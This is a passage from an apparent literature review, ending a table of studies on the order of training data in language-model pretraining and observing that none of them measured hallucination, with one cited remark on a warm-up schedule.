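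| Dai and colleagues | 160 million to 1.7 billion | Texts, by existing scores | No | Loss, accuracy |
| Luo and colleagues (2025) | 1.5 billion | Web pages, by quality | No | Loss, accuracy |
| *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* | 0.63 and 2.99 billion | Mathematical and general text | No | Loss |
| Luo and colleagues (*Puro-2B*) | 2 billion | Texts within each source, by quality | No | Accuracy |
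| Liu and colleagues | 8 billion | Facts stage before skill stage | Yes | False claims, accuracy |

None of the pretraining studies in the table measured hallucination. A limited search found no study that pretrained models on the same text in different orders and counted their confident false answers. Many of the accuracy tests are multiple choice, so a model cannot decline to answer.

The closest hint of an answer is still Zucchet and colleagues' remark that their warm-up schedule, which adds invented people gradually, hardly changed the signs of hallucination.
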